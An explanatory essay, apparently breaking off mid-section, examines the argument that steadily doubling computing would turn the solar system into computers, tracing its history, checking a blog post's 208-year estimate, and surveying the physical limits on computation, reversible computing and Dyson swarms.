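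Economic history offers a loose precedent. In a later thread, Hanson quoted a description of his own curve-fitting, in which the world economy's doubling time had fallen in a few fairly sudden steps, separated by long periods of steady growth. Extrapolating this pattern suggested another step within decades, to a doubling time of about two years. According to the description, however, the pattern deserves little credence without a model of why the steps occur.

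An economy of self-copying factories would add computing capacity purely by using more matter, so the growth could last only until silicon, land or power ran out.

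## How does doubling lead to a solar system made of computers?

Once factories have used up the land or power on Earth, further growth has to draw on the rest of the solar system. In the popular argument, this follows simply from the doubling of computing. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Installed computing keeps doubling at a roughly steady pace.
2. The computing that people can get from each kilogram and each joule stops rising, because physics limits both.
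3. Installed computing keeps doubling anyway, by using more matter and energy.
4. The matter and energy available on Earth run out.
5. Growth continues with asteroids, moons and planets, and with the sunlight that misses Earth.

Popular versions of the argument tend to go straight from the first premise to the conclusion. People leave out the third premise because they describe Moore's law as a law about computing in general. The physicist Seth Lloyd, quoted in Edge's *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), wrote that the information computers can process, and the rate at which they process it, had "doubled every 18 months, a phenomenon known as Moore's law". Anyone who reads the law that way will expect the doubling to continue whether or not chips improve.

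### The missing step

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses a pile of sand to explain how chips could improve without using more matter. A pile stands for 1 and no pile stands for 0. Half the sand still makes a pile, so it records the same bit, and the other half can record another. Moore's law worked mostly by this kind of halving, though larger chips helped.

Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. If the transistors had stayed the same size, the later chip would have needed 18,700 times as much silicon as the earlier one, or about 0.2 square metres. Its actual area was about 2 square centimetres.

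Once each bit uses only one grain of sand, doubling the number of bits takes twice as much sand. We can't predict from the earlier halvings how fast anyone will collect it. Smaller transistors were also cheaper, which attracted customers who helped fund the next generation. That cycle ends once transistors stop shrinking. The third premise therefore needs its own justification. Someone must want ever more computers that are no better than the last ones, and must be able to build them at an exponential pace.

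Installed computing can grow quickly for a while if people add more computers, as AI computing has done recently. But that growth depends on AI taking a larger share of the world's money and electricity. Once the share is large, computing can grow little faster than the economy that supplies it. If the economy grew by 2.3 percent a year, the rate Murphy assumed for energy use, computing that kept pace with it would double every 30 years.

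*A Black Cloud of Computation* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) describes a quantitative study of the fourth premise by the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues. They started from the Landauer limit, the least heat released when one bit is erased, and estimated that at the current rate of growth, computing would in about a century need more power than Earth receives from the Sun. The estimate relies on the third premise, since it assumes that growth continues at this rate until then.

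Even if Earth's supply runs out, growth could stop or continue without using the other planets. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports that the same researchers looked instead at the carbon-rich dust that ageing giant stars blow into space, which could form enormous computing clouds around those stars.

### Who made the argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument that did not depend on shrinking transistors. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) predicted machines that think as well as people within about ten years, which was decades too early. Moravec argued that such machines could build orbiting power stations more cheaply than people could, because they would not need air, gravity or pleasant surroundings. They could also turn lunar material into automatic factories, and their numbers would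 double much faster than those of human colonies. He thought that societies compete as organisms do, and that "those that can sustain the most rapid expansion dominate sooner or later". The paper ends with a merged mind spreading outwards from the solar system, "converting non-life into mind".

Moravec meant this as a prediction, and he gave a reason for the third premise. If several societies compete, the ones that expand fastest end up with most of the matter, even if no other society wants more computers. This reasoning applies only where several groups are free to expand and none can stop the others. It also favours expansion in general rather than computing in particular, since a society that wins by building factories and solar collectors may need only enough processors to run them.

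Fourteen years later, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) expected expansion into space to come before miniaturisation, whereas in the five premises miniaturisation ends before expansion begins. As robots spread through space and unclaimed territory shrank, they would compete by making better use of the matter they already held, which would make miniaturisation more valuable.

Moravec also estimated that the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms could store 10⁵⁴ bits, at a hundred atoms per bit. He allowed 10¹⁸ bits for a person and their immediate surroundings, so a city of a million people would take 10²⁴ bits and the solar system would have room for 10³⁰ cities. Nearly all of those atoms are in the Sun, and the planets alone would hold roughly a hundredth as many cities. The estimate covers storage but not the energy needed to run the cities. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), he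 repeated the prediction that machines would work on ever smaller scales "until coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought".

Members of the Extropians mailing list designed very large computers to see how far physics would let them go. An early idea was the "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a giant planet. Robert Bradbury thought Perry Metzger had probably come up with it (*A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, 2004). In the late 1990s, Bradbury designed the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. Layers of computers surround a star, and each layer runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

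Bradbury combined two ideas that appeared within six months of each other. In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture on building things at the smallest scales, and in June 1960 Freeman Dyson published a paper on civilizations that surround their star to use its light. Dyson imagined a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits, although many later accounts described a solid sphere. Bradbury credited Eric Drexler, who wrote about molecular machines, with helping him connect the two ideas. Bradbury also drew on microbiology, in which one organism can live off what another produces.

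Bradbury wanted to "explore the limits of computing". In a December 1999 message, he called his paper "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. He also agreed with a reader that a larger brain thinks more slowly, because signals take longer to cross it, and that "getting larger has diminishing returns on investment". Light takes about 17 minutes to cross Earth's orbit. This delay makes a single mind of that size less attractive, but it hardly matters to computers working on separate problems.

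Anders Sandberg, who was exploring the same designs in 1999, gave an economic reason for growth to continue. He argued that beings that process information expand to fill their niche, and that this expansion creates new demands, including the need to find more resources when existing ones become scarce. He expected this to produce exponential growth until it met the limits of physics and technology or entered "another regime". Such demand would support the third premise, but it doesn't determine the doubling time.

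Kurzweil (2002) came closest to spelling out the missing step in *The Intelligent Universe*, where he asked of machine intelligence, "Does it grow in or does it grow out?" Growing in means computing with finer pieces of matter, as happens under Moore's law, and growing out means using more matter. He thought both were already happening, but mostly growth inwards. He expected that growth to reach a limit at scales far smaller than an atom. Intelligence would then expand mainly outwards and saturate Earth and the solar system "sometime in the 22nd century".

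Kurzweil concluded that intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years. He assumed that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold each decade, which multiplies it by 10⁹⁰ over thirty decades, and 10⁹⁰ was also Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the universe. But this rate came from decades in which chips were shrinking, and Kurzweil never justified applying it to expansion through space. He expected growth to continue outwards because, he argued, seeking "ever-greater horizons" is in the nature of intelligence and evolution.

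His 300-year timeline also requires faster-than-light travel, which he called a conjecture. If a civilization spreads at a fixed speed, the volume it reaches grows with the cube of time, so each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before. This limit matters between the stars but much less within the solar system, where light crosses the orbit of Neptune in about eight hours.

Kurzweil has kept to the prediction. In a 2003 interview, *The technology of universal intelligence*, he said that "we will ultimately saturate all of the matter and energy in our area". *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes a "Sixth Epoch" in which intelligence spreads through the universe and reorganizes ordinary matter for computing. Kurzweil presents the computing power that a dollar buys, which he says doubles about every sixteen months, as the basis for his forecasts. Better price-performance can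 increase demand for computers, but the trend doesn't measure how fast people can turn matter into computers.

The best-known picture of the result is Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which computers come to use much of the solar system's mass in the course of a century. One character, Manfred, judges worlds by how many instructions per second they perform per milligram. He dismisses Mars as "dumb mass at the bottom of a gravity well" and wants to dismantle it and the Moon to "turn all the available dumb matter into computronium". A review on the website Fourmilab calls the plot essentially Kurzweil's scenario. The novel illustrates that scenario but isn't evidence that it will happen. The writer Warren Ellis quoted Manfred's speech beside a real proposal for lunar industry that aimed to turn the Moon into "a planet-scale supercomputer".

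Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. The word is older than the novel and was the headline of Science News' *Computronium* (1990). When a member of the Extropians list asked where the word came from, Leitl (1998) pointed to a chapter by the physicist Norman Margolus. Margolus expected the most powerful computers of the distant future to be crystal-like arrays of identical computing elements, which would be easier to design, build and test than a mixture of parts. Dismantling planets to make such a material was a separate idea.

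Later definitions of computronium differ on what it should maximize. Kurzweil defines it as matter "organized at the ultimate density of computation". Fourmilab's review describes it as doing the most computation possible "given its mass and the free energy of its environment", where free energy means energy available to do work. The second definition is more useful for a solar system, because even the densest possible computer needs power to run.

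### The 208-year calculation

*What if Moore's Law Never Ends?*, an undated blog post, assumes that transistors have almost finished shrinking, so a chip can gain more of them only by getting bigger. If the number of transistors keeps doubling, the chip needs as much power as a toaster in 10 years and as much as a large city in 50. It uses up the solar system after 208 years, the Milky Way after 306 and the observable universe after 378. Reaching the last two in that time would require travel faster than light, as the post acknowledges.

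The post leaves out some of its inputs, but readers can infer them from its results. It gives the chip's power use after 150 years as 7.56 × 10²³ watts, which is 20 watts doubled 75 times, so the doubling time is two years and the first chip uses 20 watts. In 208 years there are 104 doublings, which multiply the chip's mass by 2 × 10³¹. The planets together weigh about 2.7 × 10²⁷ kilograms, so the first chip must weigh about 0.13 grams, which is reasonable for a piece of silicon slightly smaller than a fingernail. The dates for the galaxy and the universe imply nearly the same starting mass, which suggests that "the entire solar system" here means the planets without the Sun.

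The 208-year figure therefore comes from the mass of one small chip, the mass of the planets and a doubling time of two years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years to reach the target mass |
|---|---|
| As in the post | 208 |
| Include the Sun's mass in the target | 227 |
| Start from 20 million chips instead of one | 159 |
| First shrink transistors to a thousandth of their mass, at the same pace | 228 |
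| Double every 18 months | 156 |
| Double every 3 to 4 years | 312 to 416 |
| Grow by 2.3 percent a year | about 3,200 |

The doubling time is the assumption that matters most and has the least support. The post's estimate applies Moore's two-year doubling time for transistor counts to the mass of a chip whose transistors no longer shrink. According to the post, transistor counts now double only every three to four years, which alone would add one to two centuries to the estimate.

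The post makes a similar mistake about cost when it assumes that the price keeps halving with each doubling, so that a computer the size of a planet would cost "virtually nothing". If the price per transistor halves whenever the number of transistors doubles, the whole chip always costs the same. But the price fell because each transistor needed less silicon, and here the amount per transistor stays fixed. The post concedes that the raw materials alone ought to be very expensive, and suggests that self-reproducing robots in the asteroid belt might solve the problem. Such robots would supply the missing step, much as Moravec's lunar factories would, but the growth rate would then depend on how fast the robots copy themselves, not on Moore's law.

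Some of the post's other figures are unreliable. It says that powering the chip after 150 years would take solar panels covering 1,700 times Earth's surface, at 85 percent efficiency. In full sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre, the panels would need to cover 1.7 million times that area, so the post appears to be off by a factor of a thousand. It also says the chip grows from the size of Texas to the size of Earth's surface between years 100 and 150, but 25 doublings would enlarge it 34-million-fold, and Earth's surface is only about 730 times as large as Texas.

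More seriously, the post leaves out power after year 150 and covers only mass. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the chip starts at 20 watts and its power use doubles every two years, it would need the Sun's entire output by year 168, when it would weigh about as much as the asteroid belt. By year 208 it would need the output of a million Suns.

On the post's assumptions, growth would stop about 40 years early, when the chip was using all the Sun's power but contained only about a millionth of the planets' mass. If the collectors, cooling and structure weighed a thousand times as much as the silicon, the whole machine would contain about a thousandth of the planets' mass at that point. To use all of the planets' mass at once, each kilogram of the machine would still have to run on about a thousandth as much power.

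## How much computing does physics allow per kilogram and per joule?

More efficient chips would postpone the date when growth uses up the Sun's power, but not indefinitely. Erasing information always releases some minimum amount of heat. Physics also limits how fast a computer with a given amount of energy can run, and how much it can store in a given space.

### The heat released by erasing a bit

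In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that a computer must release heat whenever it erases a bit. He started from the fact that the basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so someone who knew exactly what every particle was doing now could in principle calculate what each was doing a minute ago. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, which would turn two states into one if nothing else changed. The difference must therefore survive somewhere else. If it survives in another bit, the computer has only moved the information, as Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of atoms, where nobody can read it.

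Physicists measure such unreadable information as entropy. If a system could be in any of W microscopic states, its entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Pushing one unknown bit into the surroundings doubles W, which raises their entropy by k ln 2. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by that amount takes heat equal to T times the increase, so the least heat per erased bit is

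E = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit at 20 °C takes at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit, so one joule can erase at most 3.6 × 10²⁰ bits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012.

Only logical operations that lose information have to release this much heat. John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that all of them do. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can tell its input from its output, and it need not release any heat. AND outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random, it loses an average of 1.19 of the two bits it receives.

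Kumar (2015) shows in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* that cooling a computer on Earth does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder chip can release less heat per erased bit. But even a perfect refrigerator needs work to pump that heat to warmer surroundings, and the heat and work together equal the original heat multiplied by T(surroundings)/T(chip). Multiplying the chip's Landauer limit, k × T(chip) × ln 2, by that ratio cancels the chip's temperature and leaves k × T(surroundings) × ln 2. Only colder surroundings, such as deep space, lower the total.

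### How fast a kilogram can compute

To change a bit, a computer has to move some physical system into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system needs at least πħ/2E seconds for this. Here E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

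2E/πħ

logical operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. The computer must contain this energy but need not use it up. The Landauer limit, by contrast, concerns energy that leaves as heat.

Lloyd applied the bound to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He counted all the energy in its mass, which is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². This gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations per second. The limit doesn't depend on the laptop's design, because dividing the energy among twice as many parts makes each part half as fast.

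Real computers are far slower, mainly because nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their atoms and does no computing. They also use huge numbers of electrons to represent each bit. Lloyd notes that some small quantum computers, which store a bit in a single atomic nucleus, already flip their bits as fast as the available energy allows. These computers are still slow because the energy of a nucleus in a magnetic field is tiny.

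### How much a litre can store

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits. Entropy depends on the same count of states, so a system's greatest possible entropy, S, determines its greatest possible memory:

bits = S/(k × ln 2)

To find the maximum entropy of the ultimate laptop, Lloyd imagined turning the whole kilogram into radiation inside the litre. The radiation would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin and an entropy of 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits of memory. The estimate leaves out other particles that could form at such temperatures, but including them would change it little, since even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would multiply the memory by ten.

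Spreading the same energy over a larger volume increases the memory without changing the speed. Memory grows with the fourth root of the volume, so 10,000 litres would hold ten times as many bits as one litre.

When the ultimate laptop uses all its memory, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. A bit can flip nearly ten billion times while light crosses the litre, so distant parts must work almost independently. Squeezing the machine shortens the delay but reduces the memory. At the extreme, the machine becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, which would hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits and evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute anything useful.

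### What ordinary matter could do

Lloyd did not expect anyone to build the ultimate laptop. Its memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang", and its operator would need complete control over every particle in it.

The computer would also have to correct errors. Finding a wrong bit and getting rid of the unwanted information takes at least the Landauer limit in energy. A ten-centimetre cube at 590 million kelvin radiates 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, but even that radiation could carry away only about one erroneous bit for every ten billion operations. A machine that made errors at this rate would have to take in and give off its whole mass-energy in less than a nanosecond, so Lloyd concluded that it would have to run more slowly.

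He also estimated what a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute without exploding. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit, its memory would be about a millionth of the ultimate laptop's. The electrical forces in the matter could flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of about 10⁴⁰ logical operations per second. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, flipping a bit at that rate takes about one electronvolt, comparable to the energy of a chemical bond. Flipping bits much faster would take enough energy to break the material apart.

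Heat makes even 10⁴⁰ operations a second unrealistic for a conventional one-kilogram computer. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would give off 2.8 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 160 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. With a one-kilowatt power supply, it could erase at most 3.6 × 10²³ bits a second, so power sets a much lower limit than matter does.

### How far today's chips are from the limits

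A survey by Volkan Gurses (announced in MIT Technology Review's *The Download*, 2026) compares current technology with these limits. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), computing speed is roughly 35 orders of magnitude below its limit, and chips' energy use is less than six orders of magnitude above the Landauer minimum.

*Deterministic Retrieval at Scale* (2026) lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 as 989 trillion 16-bit arithmetic operations per second. Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10³⁵ times that, but this seems to compare two kinds of operation, since Lloyd was counting logical operations.

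Long multiplication gives a rough way to convert one into the other. Multiplying two n-digit binary numbers takes n² one-digit products, each a single AND operation. Adding up the rows takes about n(n − 1) one-digit additions of about five logical operations each, which brings the total to about 6n² − 5n logical operations. The results are approximate because floating-point multiplication needs some extra work for the exponents and real circuits use faster layouts. The table assumes that each logical operation erases one bit at 20 °C.

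| Multiplication | Digits multiplied | Logical operations | Minimum energy | Energy used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point | 24 | 3,300 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 3.7 × 10⁻¹² J | 400,000 |
| 16-bit floating-point | 11 | 670 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² J | 600,000 |
| 8-bit whole number | 8 | 340 | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 0.6 × 10⁻¹² J | 600,000 |

The table uses the energies given earlier for arithmetic circuits and, in the last row, for AI data centres running at full speed, including cooling. All three ratios agree with the survey's figure of less than a million. The energy of a single switch in a modern chip, which Physics World puts in the femtojoule range, also agrees, since one femtojoule (10⁻¹⁵ joules) is about 360,000 times the Landauer limit.

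Published estimates of the gap vary much more than this, partly because they measure different things. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) gives a typical factor of 10⁵ for a logic gate, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives 10³ to 10⁶. *Deterministic Retrieval at Scale* puts current hardware about 10¹⁰ above the limit, which would be 28 picojoules, about what a general-purpose processor uses to interpret and schedule one instruction. *Photons = Tokens* also states that AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. But that figure is for producing a token (a word or part of a word), which takes about 10¹² arithmetic operations, so most of the factor comes from the number of operations rather than wasted energy.

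With the same conversion, an H100 performs about 7 × 10¹⁷ logical operations per second. The card has 80 gigabytes of memory and weighs roughly a kilogram, so it can represent a kilogram of today's technology.

| Per kilogram | H100 | Ordinary matter | Ultimate laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical operations per second | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bits of memory | 6 × 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10³¹ |

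The speed gap is therefore about 33 orders of magnitude for the ultimate laptop and 22 for ordinary matter. If every logical operation erases a bit, energy efficiency can improve by less than six orders of magnitude, or fewer than 20 doublings.

But multiplying two 32-bit numbers never requires erasing more than 64 bits, because the two inputs together hold only that many. The rest of the thousands of bits that the circuit erases are intermediate results, which a computer can get rid of without erasing.

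### Computing without erasing

In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, meaning steps whose input can be recovered from their output. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which pass through unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

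The difficulty is that a long computation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results. Erasing them would cost as much as conventional computing. Bennett's solution has three stages:

1. Run the computation forwards and keep all the intermediate results.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory, which is reversible because the memory's earlier contents are known.
3. Run the computation backwards, which returns every intermediate result to its original blank state.

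The computer now holds the input and the answer, and it has erased nothing. It has done about twice as many steps and needed enough memory to store the whole history.

A reversible computer can save memory by keeping only a few checkpoints (complete copies of its state) and recomputing the rest. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, explain that each additional checkpoint doubles the length of computation that can finish without erasing anything, but nearly triples the number of steps. With 11 checkpoints, a computer can complete 1,024 stages. This takes 59,049 steps with Bennett's version of the method, compared with 2,047 if memory is unlimited.

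### Why reversible computers still use energy

Reversible computing can avoid the Landauer limit, but correcting errors still takes energy. If a kilogram of ordinary matter performs 10⁴⁰ reversible operations a second at room temperature and uses one kilowatt to remove errors, it can correct fewer than four errors in every 10¹⁷ operations.

Computing faster also uses more energy. In an ordinary chip, a wire or gate with capacitance C, charged to voltage V, stores energy ½CV², which the chip turns into heat when the bit changes. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the supply voltage gradually, so that current never flows across a large voltage difference. If the change takes a time t much longer than the circuit's response time, RC, where R is its resistance, the circuit loses only about CV² × RC/t as heat and returns the rest of the energy to the supply. Running such a circuit ten times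 slower reduces the heat per operation to a tenth.

Ten slow circuits can therefore do the work of one fast circuit with a tenth of the heat. This is worthwhile wherever matter is plentiful and power is scarce, as would be the case for a computer built around a star. Slowing transistors down saves energy only up to a point, because they leak current constantly and a slower operation gives them more time to leak.

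Markov argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids computing with no energy, because faster operations need more of it. According to Lloyd, this energy need not become heat, because a logic gate can draw it from a battery and return it after the operation. In practice, some of the energy always becomes heat. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that reaching the Landauer limit requires a system to stay in equilibrium throughout, which is impossible for a computation that finishes in a finite time.

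Since reversible steps release some heat, erasing sometimes uses less energy. Thumann and Soloveichik calculated which mixture of reversible steps and erasures uses the least energy for computations that pass through a sequence of states. If erasing a checkpoint uses less energy than one reversible step, the computer should erase every checkpoint as soon as it can. If erasing uses more, the best plan for a long computation is to repeat a block of reversible steps and erase one checkpoint after each block. For example, if an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible step and there is room for four checkpoints, the computer should advance four stages at a time, using nine reversible steps and one erasure. This takes as much energy as 17 reversible steps, while erasing after every stage would take as much as 36.

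### Reversible hardware

Engineers have been building reversible circuits for decades. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips with ordinary transistors. These chips return most of the switching energy to a special power supply that recycles it. The same amount of power still flows into the chip, so the supply has to store and return large amounts of energy each cycle with very little loss.

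That supply is the main obstacle. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) predicts that reversible logic would cut electricity use by a factor of 10 to 1,000. But most designs rely on an inductor, which does not shrink along with the transistors. The paper proposes putting a layer of superconducting inductors on top of the chip, which would work only at very low temperatures. The company Vaire Computing uses resonators instead. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for an AI machine, rules out resonators as too large because one can be 34 micrometres across. At the density of Huawei's latest phone chip, more than 200,000 transistors would fit in the same area.

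Superconducting circuits have come closest to the Landauer limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that dissipated 24kT per junction, about 35 times the limit at its operating temperature. Markov mentions reversible superconducting circuits that went below the limit at about 4 kelvin, but says they apparently cannot scale to large sizes.

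### A memory bit at five times the limit

In October 2026, Fridman, Keren and colleagues described a memory element that would need only about five times the Landauer limit to erase (*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*). The bit is the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. Irregularities in the film hold the vortex in one of two positions a few nanometres apart, which can represent 0 and 1.

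The researchers pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor 300 nanometres above the film. When the vortex jumps between the two positions, its motion lags behind the force, and the size of the lag shows how much energy it loses in each cycle. For one pair of positions, the loss was as low as four times the Landauer limit.

A full cycle moves the vortex twice, but an erasure moves it at most once, and not at all in the half of cases where the bit is already 0. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated the erasure of a random bit, using the measured properties of the vortex's positions. The simulated erasure used about five times the energy limit at 150,000 operations a second, and they expect about ten times the limit at 250 million.

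The bit would also be a poor memory. In the pair of positions used for the simulation, heat alone made the vortex jump about 7,000 times a second, so the bit would lose its contents in a fraction of a millisecond. Other pairs in the same film held the vortex far more securely but took more energy to switch.

Cooling removes much of the apparent saving. Five times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin is 2 × 10⁻²² joules, about five million times less than one femtojoule. A perfect refrigerator would multiply the energy by 70, to five times the room-temperature limit, and cut the advantage to a factor of about 70,000. Real refrigerators need more work. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, also warns that refrigeration considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage. The comparison is also between a memory bit and a transistor, and it leaves out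 the wiring and circuits that would read the bit.

### Limits that apply sooner

Markov considers bounds like Lloyd's too loose to affect practical computers. He cites Lloyd as giving Moore's law another 150 years (Lloyd's own figure is 250), while the chip industry gave it 10 to 20 in its roadmap at the time. Manufacturing, wiring, heat and cost all become obstacles much earlier.

Reliability is one of them. A transistor uses an energy barrier to keep electrons on the correct side. In Kumar's model, a barrier equal to the Landauer limit is so low that heat carries electrons over it half the time. Reducing errors to one in 10¹⁵ requires a barrier of about 35kT, or 50 times the limit. A circuit that turns this energy into heat each time it switches can therefore improve on today's chips by a factor of about 10,000, rather than 600,000. That removes about six of the remaining doublings in energy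 efficiency.

Lower voltages could provide part of that improvement. Markov puts the lowest workable supply voltage at about 200 millivolts, a fifth of what chips used in 2014. Since switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, this would cut it by a factor of 25. He reports that circuits running near or below the threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy, but they are slower.

Wires are a bigger problem. In the processors Markov examined, wires and the repeaters that strengthen their signals used 30 to 60 percent of the energy, and half or more of all gates were repeaters. Better logic, reversible or not, does not reduce that share.

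Packing switches close together also concentrates the heat. Kumar estimated the smallest workable switch at 1.5 nanometres across. A flat layer of such switches, each running at full speed and using only the Landauer minimum, would give off 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre. That is about 600 times what the Sun's surface emits per square centimetre, so a real chip would have to space its switches out or run them far more slowly.

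The limit Markov finds most realistic comes from the time processors need to communicate. In 1988 David Fisher considered how much faster a task can finish when any number of processors share it. In t steps, a signal travels a distance proportional to t, so it can reach at most about t² processors on a flat chip or t³ in a solid block. Each processor can do at most t steps of work in that time, for a total of about t³ or t⁴. A task of 10¹² steps therefore takes at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip or 1,000 in a solid block, however many processors are available. The bound applies to a single task, so a larger computer can still do more tasks at once.

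Engineers have overcome some of the limits on Markov's list. Diffraction once seemed to prevent light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres from printing details much smaller than about 70 nanometres, but chipmakers used it for the 14-nanometre generation. Markov wrote in 2014 that computing's power use could not keep doubling every year because power stations take time to build, yet the power used by AI computing has recently doubled about every year. Fisher's bound is harder to avoid. It depends only on the speed of signals and the number of dimensions of space, so it would apply even to a computer the size of a planet.

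## How much computing could the Sun and planets support?

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times as much as reaches Earth. At 290 kelvin (17 °C), the Landauer limit is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so the Sun's whole output could erase 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) assumes that a tenth of the energy is lost converting sunlight into useful power, and arrives at about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. It also assumes that one arithmetic operation on 32-bit numbers takes about a thousand bit operations, which gives at most 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. For the 8-bit operations that AI chips perform, the total would be about 10²² times the world's installed AI computing in March 2026.

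Computers that erase a bit at every step could not exceed 10⁴⁷ steps a second, though reversible ones might. Reliable switching in practical machines takes about fifty times the Landauer limit, which lowers the maximum to about 2.5 × 10⁴⁵. At the efficiency of today's AI data centres, roughly 0.6 picojoules per 8-bit operation, the Sun could power 6 × 10³⁸ such operations a second, or 10¹⁶ times the total capacity installed as of March 2026.

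### Why a swarm and not a shell

Using all of this light would require surrounding the Sun with collectors. Dyson argued in a 1960 paper that a civilization whose energy supply kept growing exponentially could end up occupying "an artificial biosphere which completely surrounds its parent star". He credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*. Replying to readers' letters about the paper, he said that he had meant a swarm and that a solid shell was "mechanically impossible". Wright (2020) explains the problems with a solid shell.

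A shell around the Sun couldn't stay up by orbiting, as planets do, because its poles would stay still even if it spun. Its own stiffness would have to hold it up, as in an arch. Wright calculates that a shell ten metres thick, with the density of water, would buckle unless it were about a billion times stiffer than carbyne, the strongest known material. A shell 100 kilometres thick and ten times less dense would still be about 10,000 times too weak. At Earth's distance from the Sun, this thicker shell would also weigh more than the Sun, and its own gravity would crush it.

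The shell would also drift. The Sun's pulls on the different parts of a uniform shell cancel out even when the Sun is off centre, so nothing would bring the shell back after a nudge. Thrusters could hold it in place by throwing off some of its mass. But if another object as heavy as Jupiter came within one astronomical unit (au, the distance from Earth to the Sun), a shell of Jupiter's mass would throw off all its mass in about 200 years by Wright's rough formula, even with the Sun's entire output driving the thrusters.

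Separate collectors avoid both problems, but they shade each other. If they follow random orbits and have the same total area as a complete sphere, they catch 63 percent of the light. Catching 95 percent takes three times that area. The collectors can also collide, and the fragments cause further collisions. Project Dyson (2026) quotes the astronomer Brian Lacki's conclusion that most swarms would be destroyed within a few million years if nobody maintained them.

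The collectors can be very thin. Sunlight pushes on whatever absorbs it, and this push balances the Sun's gravity for a sheet weighing 0.8 grams per square metre, about the same as the thinnest gold leaf. Sunlight would push a lighter sheet away from the Sun. Enough of this film to cover a sphere at Earth's distance would weigh about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a tenth of the mass of the asteroid belt.

### Larger swarms are cooler

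A swarm has to radiate away all the energy it absorbs, because storing the Sun's output for long would heat it until it disintegrated. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. A larger swarm spreads the same power over more surface, so its temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the Sun. At 1 au, collectors that radiate only from their outer side would be at about 390 kelvin. Earth is cooler because it radiates from its whole surface, which has four times the area of the disc that catches sunlight. A swarm at 290 kelvin would have to be 1.8 au from the Sun.

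A cooler swarm uses less energy to erase each bit, and it can turn more of the sunlight into useful work. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, combines the two effects:

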